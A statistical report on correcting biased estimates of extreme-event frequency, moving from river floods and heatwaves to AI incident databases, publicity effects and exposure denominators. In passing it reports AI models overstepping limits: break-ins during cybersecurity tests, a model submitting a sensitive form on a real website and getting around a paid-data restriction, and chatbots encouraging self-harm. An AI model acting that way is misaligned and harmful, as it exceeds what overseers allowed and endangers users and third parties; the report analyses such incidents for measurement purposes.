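A *bootstrap correction* estimates the bias by simulation. The analyst fits a distribution, generates many artificial records from it using the same stopping rule, and re-estimates the value from each record. The average difference between these estimates and the fitted value is the estimated bias, which the analyst subtracts from the original estimate. This assumes that the bias is about the same at the fitted parameters as at the true ones, which is questionable if the trigger event has badly distorted the fit. The corrected return levels were generally no better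 than those from partial conditioning and took far more computing.

### How the conditional estimates perform

The results below show how the conditional estimates of the 200-year level performed in Barlow and colleagues' simulations of yearly maxima. The root-mean-square error combines an estimate's bias with its scatter from record to record.

| Rule and method | Bias | Root-mean-square error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
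|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, full | Close to zero | Often below the standard estimate's, especially for heavy tails | Good, especially for heavy tails |
| Fixed threshold, partial | Too low | Most consistently the lowest | Mostly 80–95% |
| Variable threshold, full | Too low | Generally below the standard estimate's | 99–100% for common triggers, about 90% for rarer ones |
| Variable threshold, partial | Too low | Lowest for heavy tails | 93% for common triggers, 78–85% for rarer ones |

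Conditioning discards information, but it can make estimates of extremes more accurate because much of the scatter in the standard estimate comes from the huge last value. It doesn't improve accuracy for the average of normally distributed data, and Barlow and colleagues cite earlier work in which it removed the bias but increased the overall error. Under a variable threshold with a light tail, the advantage for extremes disappears, and both conditional estimates can be slightly worse than the standard one.

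Partial conditioning reduces the scatter by lowering the estimated shape. A heavier tail raises the chance of exceeding the threshold, so dividing by that chance penalises heavy tails. Barlow and colleagues prove that, if the location and scale are known, the shape estimated this way is always lower than the standard estimate. However, partial conditioning often gives intervals whose upper limits are too low.

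Miralles and Davison tested full conditioning on records of 200 values each. They also tested a version that leaves out the trigger event but still divides each earlier density by $F(s_i)$. When the threshold was very high, both gave much the same results as excluding the event, because dividing by $F(s_i)$, which was then nearly 1, changed little.

The conditional intervals had steady overall coverage, but they tended to extend too far down and not far enough up. With a shape parameter of −0.2, full conditioning had worse coverage and its upper limits were too low. An analyst who needs a cautious upper limit for a light-tailed variable should therefore not rely on full conditioning alone.

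### Advice on choosing

Barlow and colleagues suggest full conditioning when a large event prompted the analysis and the stopping rule is unknown. They would switch to partial conditioning if the threshold probably has a return period of less than 50 years, or if full conditioning gives an estimate or interval that is clearly too large. When the rule is known, they prefer partial conditioning for a fixed threshold with a moderate return period, particularly if the tail is heavy, and full conditioning for a variable threshold.

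The advice to switch methods when an estimate looks too large is sensible but risky. The simulations tested each method separately, not a policy of trying one and changing to the other if the answer looks wrong. A company that finds a high estimate inconvenient could easily persuade itself that the number is implausible. The analyst should write down beforehand what would count as too large, and report the estimates from both methods.

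Miralles and Davison also recommend conditioning. Analysts who can't do it could follow their advice to exclude the trigger event unless the estimated shape is negative, or they could report the estimates with and without the event as a rough range. The corrected figure fell within that range in the main analysis of the Lune and in the Vargas and Portland studies, but the insurer's example shows that it can fall outside it.

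Most rapid studies in climate science include the trigger event without comment, according to Miralles and Davison, while a few exclude it to avoid bias. World Weather Attribution's 2020 protocol describes a compromise that leaves the event out but requires the fitted distribution to give it a nonzero probability, since it did happen. With conditioning, the event can stay in the data, so this requirement is unnecessary.

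### The river Lune

The Lune record contains 48 yearly maximum flows from Caton, near Lancaster, for 1968 to 2015. The flow of 1,740 cubic metres per second in December 2015 was the highest ever measured on a UK river. Using data up to 2014, the estimated return period for a flood of that size was 2,561 years. Including the 2015 flood reduced the estimate to 188 years.

The 200-year level changed just as sharply. The standard estimate must be slightly above 1,740, since 1,740 is its 188-year level. The estimate without the 2015 flood must be below 1,568, since 1,568 is its 550-year level. An engineer designing a flood wall would get very different specifications from two records that differ by one year.

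Barlow and colleagues applied all four methods with their illustrative fixed threshold of 1,568. The standard method gave by far the highest estimate of the 200-year level. Full conditioning gave the next highest, then partial conditioning, both only slightly above exclusion. The estimated shapes followed the same order, at 0.04, −0.04, −0.05 and −0.07. On this analysis, a wall built to the standard estimate would be much higher than necessary.

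Full conditioning gave a wider interval than exclusion, which seems right after such a surprising flood, but its upper limit was below that of the standard interval. Partial conditioning gave a slightly narrower interval than exclusion. For thresholds with return periods of 90 to 550 years, the range that fits the Lune, full conditioning had 94–95% coverage in the simulations. Partial conditioning and exclusion probably have only 85–95% coverage. Their lower limits are more dependable and were below the true level in almost every simulated record.

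These results depend heavily on the threshold. As Barlow and colleagues raised it from the 1995 level to the 2015 level, both conditional estimates fell, and the interval from full conditioning became fourteen times narrower. That interval was wider than the standard one at the 1995 level, but at the 2015 level the upper limits from both conditional methods were well below even the upper limit from exclusion.

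This happens because, as in the insurer's example, a flood that only just passes the threshold suggests a short tail. Barlow and colleagues call this finding "unexpected but helpful", and it is helpful if the threshold is real, such as the top of a wall. If nobody knows the real threshold and an analyst picks a number just below the latest flood, the narrow interval is an artefact of that choice. A lower threshold, which the 1995 flooding arguably justifies, would give a higher and less certain estimate.

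The variable rule was similarly sensitive. The interval from full conditioning went from almost twice as wide as the standard one at the shortest return period Barlow and colleagues tried to less than half as wide at the longest. They did not correct the 1995 value, because it had not ended the record. They expected the true return period to be towards the low end of the range, because all the events in this range are so rare.

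A jump in the estimate after a big flood doesn't prove that the new estimate is too high. The standard estimate also rose sharply after the 1995 flood, and the rise might have looked like an obvious overreaction at the time. But the estimate stayed fairly steady over the next twenty years and remained higher than before 1995, so the earlier estimates may have been too low. Barlow and colleagues also added a linear trend to see whether floods were getting larger. The estimated trend jumped after both floods, but by much less in 2015, and it was not significantly different from zero.

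### Rainfall in Vargas

For the 1999 disaster in Vargas, Miralles and Davison fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to rainfall above 12 millimetres from 1961 to 1999, with the early 100-year level as the stopping threshold. The estimated return period of the 1999 event was:

| Method | Return period (years) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 464 | 352–647 |
| Full conditioning | 882 | 597–1,447 |
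| Exclusion | 1,207 | 766–2,182 |

Leaving out the event multiplied the standard figure by 2.6 but made little difference to the conditional fit, apart from raising the upper limit. This is a practical advantage of conditioning, because the result depends less on whether analysts include the event, and they might reasonably decide either way.

The standard estimate also depended on the choice of data. When Miralles and Davison used only each year's largest rainfall, the standard return period fell to about 250 years, because there were fewer values and the 1999 event had more influence. The conditional estimate stayed close to its earlier value. An AI analyst choosing between yearly maxima and individual losses could see a similar difference, and should try both if there is enough data.

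The intervals in the table treat this illustrative stopping rule as known, so the real uncertainty is greater.

### Heatwaves in Portland and Jodhpur

In June 2021 the temperature at Portland International Airport in Oregon reached 46.7°C, breaking the previous record of 41.7°C. Miralles and Davison estimated a return period for the new record of 736 years with a standard fit (95% interval 147 to 5,744 years) and 1,830 years with full conditioning (183 to 16,987 years). The correction more than doubled the estimate, but the change was small compared with the uncertainty.

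When they excluded the Portland event, its estimated return period was infinite, with or without conditioning, because 46.7°C was above the fitted distribution's maximum possible temperature. This is the exception to their advice to exclude the event. It also limits a related recommendation, that anyone who must give a return period for the trigger event should use a conditional fit that leaves it out. At Portland, that fit assigns zero probability to a temperature that had just occurred, so they prefer full conditioning with the event included when the shape parameter is negative.

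They also estimated how much more likely a temperature above 41.7°C was in 2021 than in 1951. With the event in the data, the ratio was 3.3 using a standard fit and 3.8 using full conditioning. Without the event, it was 1.4, or 1.5 with conditioning. Including the event therefore changed the ratio much more than conditioning the likelihood did. The interval for the standard ratio, 3.20 to 3.44, looks far too narrow for an estimate from one weather station. It is based on a standard error, a method that Belzile and Davison found very unreliable for return levels.

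Someone asking whether AI failures are getting worse would face the same difficulty. If most of the evidence for an increase comes from the failure that prompted the question, correcting for the stopping rule may not be enough to answer it.

For the 2016 heatwave in Jodhpur, India, conditioning raised the estimated return period from 51 years to 80, with a 95% interval of 31 to 147 years. Miralles and Davison then re-estimated the return levels for every year from 2011 to 2021. The standard estimates jumped in 2016, the year of the trigger event, and declined slowly as ordinary summers diluted its effect, while the conditional estimates stayed steady.

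The conditional fit was extended beyond 2016 by applying the correction to the values up to the heatwave and ordinary densities to the later ones, which needed no correction because those summers entered the record whatever their temperature. A company that updates its estimate a year after an AI failure could likewise leave the new data uncorrected. It should keep correcting the earlier data for the original trigger, because that part of the record still ends with the failure that prompted the estimate.

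The dataset had no reading for the 2016 extreme at nearby Bikaner, so Miralles and Davison used the relationship between the two stations to estimate return levels there. Without conditioning, those estimates jumped too, as the estimates for a related series had in their simulations.

Steady estimates are convenient for people who set premiums or building standards, but they may be inaccurate. A method that barely reacts to an extreme event works well if the event was a fluke, but not if it revealed a heavier tail. Nobody knows the true return levels at Jodhpur, so the evidence for conditioning comes mainly from the simulations.

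### More accurate intervals for small samples

Conditioning corrects for the stopping rule, but the resulting intervals still use approximations designed for large samples. Belzile and Davison tested whether *higher-order inference*, a set of more accurate approximations, improves them. If $\psi$ is the quantity of interest, such as a return level, the ordinary method calculates

$$R(\psi) = \operatorname{sign}(\hat\psi-\psi)\sqrt{2\{\ell_p(\hat\psi)-\ell_p(\psi)\}}$$

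Here $\ell_p(\psi)$ is the logarithm of the profile likelihood and $\hat\psi$ is the best-fitting value. The 95% interval contains every $\psi$ for which $R$ is between −1.96 and 1.96, as if $R$ followed a standard normal distribution. The error in that assumption shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The higher-order method replaces $R$ with

$$R^*(\psi) = R(\psi) + \frac{1}{R(\psi)}\log\frac{Q(\psi)}{R(\psi)}$$

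where $Q$ comes from a simpler model that closely matches the original one near the observed data. The error then shrinks in proportion to $1/n^{3/2}$.

For yearly maxima, the higher-order intervals improved too little on the ordinary ones to be worth the trouble. For events above a threshold, the ordinary intervals had good overall coverage, but their upper limits could be too low more than twice as often as intended. The higher-order intervals were usually better with more than about 50 events. With 20 events, they were up to twice as wide as the ordinary ones and no longer reliable. Many AI loss records probably contain fewer than 50 large losses, so the method may be least dependable for the records analysts would most like to use it on.

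Higher-order inference does not replace conditioning. Belzile and Davison used higher-order and ordinary methods to estimate the median of the largest daily rainfall in 50 years from the Vargas data, with a stopping threshold of 282 millimetres in a day. The higher-order method gave a much larger estimate and upper limit than the ordinary one with the standard likelihood, but the two nearly agreed with full conditioning.

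The choice of likelihood changed the conclusion about the 410 millimetres of rain that fell on 15 December 1999. Belzile and Davison tested whether the median 50-year maximum could be that high. Full conditioning gave a p-value of about 0.02 with both the ordinary and the higher-order method, so the rainfall was significantly more extreme than a typical 50-year maximum. The standard likelihood gave 0.095 with the ordinary method and 0.28 with the higher-order one, and neither is low enough to support that conclusion. The higher-order method, though more precise, moved the uncorrected result further from the corrected one.

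### Related problems and recent work

No newer correction for stopping rules seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, but recent work examines other choices that affect the same estimates. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) uses simulations to compare ways of picking $u$, the level above which events are modelled. This level is separate from the stopping threshold, and changing either can change the result. The simulations include rounded values and clusters of related events, both of which are likely in AI loss data. *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) examines the tail shape assumed when comparing an extreme event's probability with and without human emissions.

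A fit can also mislead for reasons unrelated to timing. *On the attribution of weather events to climate change* (Sherman, Huybers and Tziperman, 2023) re-examined three studies by World Weather Attribution, whose fits to observations let the distribution of extremes shift with global temperature. When Sherman and colleagues applied this method to a simulated climate with no change in greenhouse gases, they still found a strong link between extremes and global temperature, because natural cycles such as El Niño had affected both. World Weather Attribution also requires evidence from climate models before it attributes an event to climate change.

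They recommend checking whether the extra trend parameter improves the fit by more than chance would. For one parameter, twice the gain in log-likelihood should exceed 3.8. For a drought in Madagascar, they concluded that they had too few data points for any meaningful attribution. An analyst who adds a trend to a short AI record should expect a similar shortage of data, and conditioning won't help with it.

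### A guide to the choices

Miralles and Davison have published their Python code, so trying several methods and thresholds need not take long. The table combines their advice with advice from Barlow and colleagues and from Belzile and Davison.

| Situation | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A large event prompted the analysis and the rule is unknown | Full conditioning, repeated for several plausible thresholds | The interval is very wide if the assumed threshold is low, and misleadingly narrow if it is just below the trigger event |
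| The threshold is fixed, with a moderate return period, and the tail is heavy | Partial conditioning | The upper limit may be too low |
| The threshold depends on earlier estimates | Full conditioning | The estimate tends to be too low, and coverage falls to about 90% for rare triggers |
| The threshold has a return period below 50 years, or the full estimate is implausibly large | Partial conditioning, with the full estimate also reported | The analyst may switch because the answer is unwelcome |
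| Conditioning isn't possible and the estimated shape is not negative | Exclusion | The estimate and its upper limit are usually too low |
| Conditioning isn't possible and the estimated shape is negative | Standard | The estimate is usually too high |
| Someone insists on a return period for the trigger event | Conditional fit without the event, or with it if the estimated shape is negative | The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low |
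| More data have arrived since the trigger event | Conditioning up to the event and ordinary densities afterwards | The result still depends on the threshold assumed for the earlier data |
| The record has more than about 50 events above the modelling threshold | Conditioning with higher-order intervals | The intervals are wider, and unreliable if the sample is much smaller |

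## Checking what publicity does to an AI incident database

Every correction for a stopping rule assumes that the record is complete, or at least that an event's chance of being recorded stays the same. This is a safe assumption for the river Lune, because the gauge at Caton measures the flow regardless of publicity, and a widely reported flood doesn't add forgotten floods to the earlier data. AI incident databases depend on people noticing a harm, connecting it with AI and writing about it, and people probably do all of this more after a publicised failure.

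The *recording probability* is the chance that an incident that happened ends up in a given database. If $q$ stands for this probability, $\lambda$ for the rate and $E$ for the exposure, then

$$\text{expected recorded count} = \lambda \times E \times q$$

If 100 incidents happen in each of two years, and the probability that the database records each one rises from 30% in the first year to 60% in the second, the expected count rises from 30 to 60 even though the number of incidents hasn't changed.

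Dropping the trigger event doesn't correct for incidents missing from the database. If incidents follow a Poisson process with rate $\lambda$ and each has the same independent chance $q$ of being recorded, the recorded incidents also follow a Poisson process, with rate $\lambda q$. Correcting for the timing gives a better estimate of $\lambda q$, but an analyst who wants $\lambda$ still has to find $q$. In a long record, incomplete recording can easily be a bigger problem than timing. Stopping a count at its twentieth incident inflates the estimated rate by about 5% on average, while the rate appears to double if $q$ doubles from one year to the next.

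### How incidents reach the databases

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers. Someone submits an article, and an editor decides whether it describes a distinct harm or near harm involving an AI system. Mengesha and colleagues learned from contributors that most of them submit articles they happen to read, though some use keyword alerts or search actively. Abraham and colleagues counted 1,200 incidents in October 2025, and by mid-2026 the database contained 1,460, which implies growth of roughly 400 a year. By then it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people, so a few contributors with a new interest in chatbots could visibly change the counts.

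The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs the largely automatic *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A language model then sorts the groups that involve AI into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could cause it) and unrelated news. In mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By early December the combined total was about 19,533, roughly 5,000 more.

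AIAAIC, an independent register that Charlie Pownall started in 2019, also takes suggestions from the public. Its full name refers to "incidents and controversies", so it can include a dispute over a system that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

An analyst can therefore get very different counts even without any publicity effect. Adding hazards to incidents raised the OECD's mid-2026 figure by 58%. All these databases also depend on what journalists choose to cover. An analysis by the AI Incident Database found that reports about self-driving cars grew rapidly after 2018 while coverage of robots declined, and suggested that journalists had shifted their attention.

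### Six filters between a harm and its entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to reach a public database. Suppose a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm and the case becomes national news. A second, similar case could then have a better chance at each filter:

- Somebody has to detect the harm. Parents who read about the first case may look through their own child's chat history.
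- Somebody has to attribute it to AI. A doctor or coroner may now ask about chatbots.
- A record has to exist and survive. Families may save conversations that they would otherwise have deleted.
- The record has to reach someone who reports it. Families now know that lawyers and journalists are interested.
- The database has to capture the report. If more outlets run the story, a volunteer or an automatic search is more likely to find it.
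- The report has to fall within the database's scope. Editors may become more willing to accept borderline cases.

The examples are inferences, since Mengesha and colleagues didn't measure what publicity does at each filter. They argue that biases at different filters multiply, so small changes at each one can have a large combined effect. If 80% of incidents pass each filter, only 26% pass all six. If 90% pass each one, 53% pass all six, and the count roughly doubles.

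Publicity can raise a count less when nearly every incident already enters the database. A fatal driverless-car crash that a regulator investigates is very likely to be recorded. At the other extreme, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language, and no journalist ever reports it. Publicity can raise a 95% chance of being recorded by only about a twentieth, but it can raise a 1% chance tenfold. Comparing counts before and after a publicised failure is therefore safer for deaths that authorities would investigate anyway than for disturbing conversations.

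### Four ways for a count to rise

Publicity most obviously leads people to report more of the incidents happening now. Some of the increase may also come from people reporting incidents sooner. Analysts often correct for slow reporting by scaling up the most recent months, and Abraham and colleagues multiply the latest month's deepfake count by as much as five. Suppose 20 incidents happen every month and half normally appear in the database by the end of that month. The analyst sees 10 and doubles them to get the correct total. If publicity means that 16 appear by then, the same correction gives 32 instead of 20.

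Publicity also leads people to search for old incidents. If an analyst counts incidents by the date they entered the database, ten old cases found this way look like ten new ones. Counting by the date of the harm puts them in the right years, but the counts can still mislead if the search covers some years more thoroughly than others. In the autonomous-vehicle incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied, the delay between an incident and its report averaged 170 days. The distribution they fitted implies a median of about 17 days, because a few very late reports can greatly raise the average.

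Wider definitions have a similar effect. The OECD's entries for December 1, 2026 include a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated corporate network in the UK. The OECD classes this as an incident, but a narrower definition would exclude an attack on a simulation. The entries also include the loss of US farmland to data centres, a long-running trend that is hard to count as one event. If editors start accepting cases like these after a publicised failure, the analyst has to either apply the new definition to older entries or remove the cases that meet only the new definition.

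Finally, one incident can become several entries. The OECD's monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it may treat a death, the lawsuit three months later and the settlement a year after that as separate events. Publicised cases get the most follow-up stories, so they are probably the most likely to be counted more than once. Duplicates can appear even within a single day, as two of the December 1 entries apparently describe the same AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government. The AI Incident Database avoids much of this by grouping articles under one incident, but an analyst who counted articles would still be measuring coverage. Abraham and colleagues had 565 reports for 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents, an average of 7.5 each, and 1,114 reports for 296 deepfake incidents, an average of 3.8.

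Composite stories, which describe a pattern instead of one event, can distort the count even more. Mengesha and colleagues looked for US conversations in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. Their results for the same two years differ enormously depending on what they counted:

| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
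| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Instances of harm in those AI Incident Database entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| Individual cases in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations of this kind | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

Two composite stories account for nearly all of the rise in the third row. One was about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other was about an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm. Neither was a single incident, and OpenAI's chatbot didn't become more dangerous because the company released a statistic.

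Mengesha and colleagues based the last row on OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot use rather than on incident reports, assuming that other companies' chatbots behaved similarly. Individual cases rose faster than this estimate, as we would expect if cases had become more likely to be recorded. But with only two cases in one year and six in the next, the underlying change could plausibly be anything from a halving to a thirtyfold rise. Most of the individual cases were also far more serious than a single bad reply, so the two series may not measure the same harm.

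### The comparison with California's collision reports

Researchers can compare a news-based record with a mandatory one in California, where companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads must report collisions to the Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared the official figures with the 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in the news-based record from July 2014 to February 2025.

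The two records had little in common. From January 2019, when the comparison begins, the AI Incident Database had between zero and four incidents a month, and California had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12. It rose to only 0.20 when Abraham and colleagues allowed for a two-month reporting delay, which was not statistically significant. They also used each record to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion", and the results agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. (They give the length of the comparison as 85 months, but January 2019 to February 2025 is only 74, so the exact figures need some caution.)

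The mismatch could have causes other than publicity. The 75 incidents include some that California's collision reports wouldn't, such as incidents outside the state, allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and a case involving the navigation app Waze during a wildfire. Because many of the incidents in the database aren't in the official record, dividing one count by the other wouldn't give the recording probability.

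Abraham and colleagues state that media spikes after events such as fatal crashes are short-lived and do not systematically bias reporting on autonomous vehicles, but their evidence is weak. They compared the six months before and after 17 events, including fatal crashes, new regulations and company decisions, and found no statistically significant change after any of them. The database contained only about 0.6 autonomous-vehicle incidents a month, so if the probability of recording an incident had doubled for six months, the expected number would have risen from about four to seven. A test like theirs would detect that increase less than one time in five, and their correction for multiple tests would lower the chance further.

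One of their cases suggests the opposite. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collision reports fell from six to eight a month to almost none, but the number of autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database rose slightly, a rise Abraham and colleagues attribute to the media coverage. The rise was small enough to be chance, and the database also covered other companies. Still, an analyst using only the database could not have known that Cruise's crashes had nearly stopped.

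Even if the spikes are short, they are a problem for an analyst who starts work during one. Three months of extra reporting may hardly affect a ten-year trend, but it affects all the recent data in an estimate commissioned a few weeks after a crash.

The effect may be larger for deepfakes. Abraham and colleagues used Google searches for "deepfake" to measure public attention, and adjusted for the availability of the software and the trend over time. An increase of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more recorded incidents. The 95% interval is wide, from 15% fewer incidents to about four times as many. The direction of cause is also unclear, since a wave of deepfakes would itself lead people to search for the term.

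Drug-safety researchers have studied the same question for longer, under the name "stimulated reporting". After some regulators' warnings, doctors and patients have reported the side effect much more often, while other warnings have produced no clear increase. An analyst therefore shouldn't apply a standard reduction to every count that follows a publicised AI failure.

### Incidents as a share of AI news

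Dividing the count by the total amount of AI news removes the effect of growth in AI coverage overall. The OECD's monitor can display its counts this way, and according to its page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) applies the method to 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and synthetic media. As a share of the total, coverage of some themes increased, some declined, and some rose only temporarily.

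A fall in the share of AI news events that are incidents doesn't mean AI is becoming safer. Suppose one year has 1,000 AI news events, including 100 incidents, and the next has 2,000, including 150 incidents. The share drops from 10% to 7.5% while the number of incidents rises by half. The rest of the extra news might be about stock prices and data centres, which wouldn't show how many harms journalists missed.

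The themes are more useful for checking publicity. If reports about child safety triple in the month after a publicised death while the other themes barely change, general growth in AI news can't explain the increase. But a rise in the theme's share of reports, even a temporary one, doesn't by itself show whether more children were harmed or journalists were looking harder.

### Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts

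A company with good logs can bypass several of the filters by searching its logs, but it may not think to search until something goes wrong elsewhere. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026. Anthropic would have counted no such incidents of its own before it began reviewing its cybersecurity tests on July 23. By the next day, it had found the first three of its four break-ins.

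The fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August, while Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, says the scan was needed to find all four. By Anthropic's account, the company already knew about the four when it began the scan. This affects the rate, because the scan was a later check and 481 million transcripts is not the amount of searching it took to find the incidents.

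The big scan found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence of how thorough it was. If it had a 50% chance of catching each one, it would have caught all four only 6% of the time. But at the usual 95% confidence level, the result is compatible with a chance as low as 47% per incident, so the scan could have missed about half of all such incidents. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the scan, which made them easier to find than unknown ones.

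Even the number of incidents depends on what the analyst counts. The first three took place in six test runs, four of which affected the same organisation, so the count could be three or six. Anthropic's September assessment also leaves out an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of a Claude model. That incident belongs in a count of "incidents involving Claude" but not in one limited to Anthropic's own tests.

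The first search covered 141,006 runs, but the dates are less clear. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained that the company hadn't fully answered a question about the period, models and types of test those runs covered. The period matters for estimating a rate per year, though not a rate per run. If the runs go back to February 2025, when Anthropic started running cybersecurity evaluations, three incidents is about two a year. If they cover only the four months from April 2026, when the earliest of the three happened, it is nine a year.

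In October Anthropic reported on less severe behaviour in its evaluations and internal use, as part of an effort to publish more often about its models. The report gives examples in four categories, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around a restriction on paid data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. Estimating a rate from such examples would require knowing how many runs were searched, what period they covered and how the cases were chosen.

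When a company publishes incidents more often, the probability that an incident is recorded also changes. If Anthropic describes minor incidents and a competitor keeps similar ones private, a public database will make Anthropic's models look worse. An analyst comparing companies should therefore count only incidents that each company would have found and disclosed, or compare the companies after equally thorough searches for incidents at each.

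### Telling more harm from more recording

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a stable bias cancels out. If a database captures 10% of incidents in both years, the ratio between the years is right even though both totals are far too low. They acknowledge that this works only if the method of measurement stays fixed. A publicised failure between the two years may change how people find and report incidents, and it may also be why someone wants the comparison.

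One way to detect such a change is to look at incidents that happened before the publicised failure. The failure can't have caused those incidents, so an unusual increase in entries about them must come from a change in recording. Suppose a database lists 20 incidents from 2025 on the day of a publicised failure in January 2026. Late reports normally add 10% over the following year, which would make 22. If the database lists 33 a year later, recording of the 2025 incidents has risen by half.

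If the count for 2026 is 44, incidents appear to have doubled from the uncorrected expectation of 22, but to have risen by only a third from the corrected 33. Even that increase may be too high, because people probably find recent incidents more easily than old ones. The method also requires old copies of the database, since the current version doesn't show what was missing a year ago. The AI Incident Database publishes dated snapshots, but the OECD's monitor has no bulk download. This correction is only a suggestion, since nobody seems to have tried it on AI incidents.

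Epidemiologists also estimate missing cases by comparing two lists, a method called *capture-recapture*. If the lists contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ incidents and share $m$ of them, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

For example, if one database has 40 incidents, another has 50 and they share 25, the estimated total is 80. The first database then has a recording probability of 50%. An analyst could make this estimate separately for the periods before and after a publicised failure.

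The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. AI databases break this assumption because the same news story can put an incident on both lists. This usually makes the estimated total too low and the estimated recording probability too high. If journalists ignored another 100 incidents, both databases would miss them, and the overlap between the lists would not reveal the gap. Publicity may also make the two lists overlap more, so part of a rise in the estimated recording probability may not be real.

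### What companies must report by law

Mandatory reports would depend less on journalists, but the current duties are narrow. The table gives the main terms of each law as enacted.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | August 2026 |
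| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm, and certain security breaches and losses of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | A few large frontier developers | Similar to California | 72 hours | January 2027 |

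In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, for many systems until December 2027. An analyst should therefore check whether a particular duty has taken effect before treating an absence of reports as a sign that incidents are rare. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents.

The thresholds exclude many incidents that an analyst would want to count. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-ins by Anthropic's models apparently injured nobody, so the company probably wouldn't have had to report them as a loss of control.

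Most of the reports will also stay out of public databases. Mengesha and colleagues note that under the EU's rules, reports go to different authorities, and nobody is required to combine or publish them. They add that neither state law requires public disclosure of individual incidents. California's emergency services office is due to publish anonymised summaries from 2027, which could help with totals but won't allow outside analysts to check for duplicates.

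Broader reporting laws would still not remove the effects of publicity. They would mainly help with disclosure, and a company can't disclose an incident it hasn't noticed. If another company's publicised failure leads it to search its logs, it may report several old incidents at once. A new law can also make the count jump on the day it takes effect. Regulators could limit both problems by recording when each incident happened, when the company discovered it and what prompted the discovery.

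California's rules for autonomous vehicles come closer to the river gauge. A collision is hard to miss, and companies have little discretion over whether to report one. The state also requires them to report the miles their vehicles drove in autonomous mode, whereas none of the duties in the table includes a comparable measure of use.

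## Dividing by exposure and allowing for changing systems

Where reports of use aren't mandatory, an analyst usually has to estimate the exposure. The choice of denominator can affect the estimated rate more than any correction for timing.

### Matching the denominator to the incident

A denominator should include every use that could have produced one of the counted incidents, and no others. Mengesha and colleagues suggest writing a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful events to count, and over what period. The first two parts define the exposure.

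In their study of chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it, the denominator is conversations in which US users seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, not all conversations. Suppose a chatbot mishandles 10% of these conversations every year, but their share of all conversations doubles. Harm per conversation overall also doubles, even though the chatbot treats distressed people no worse. A team testing the chatbot's replies needs the rate per self-harm conversation, while an insurer covering all its users needs the rate across all conversations.

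Mengesha and colleagues grade the evidence for harm and exposure. Direct measurement, such as official crash filings, ranks highest, followed by estimates that combine several partial sources, then ranges from experts. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should decline to give an estimate. The overall result is only as reliable as the weaker of the harm and exposure estimates.

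Dividing by exposure often fails for deliberate harms because attackers don't announce their failed attempts. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms lead to data breaches. In reports by the telecoms company Verizon, breaches made up 87% of recorded incidents at such firms in one year and 96% in the next. The firms probably dealt with most failed attacks internally, so dividing breaches by recorded incidents would make nearly every attack look successful. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that they could not classify the trend.

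### The chatbot self-harm estimate

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues scaled this up to all US chatbot users in four steps:

- ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of them were in the US.
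- ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI chatbots fell from about 75% to 60%. Allowing for the other chatbots gives 34 million weekly US users at the start of the two years and 243 million at the end.
- If 0.15% of them had such a conversation each week, there were about 4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
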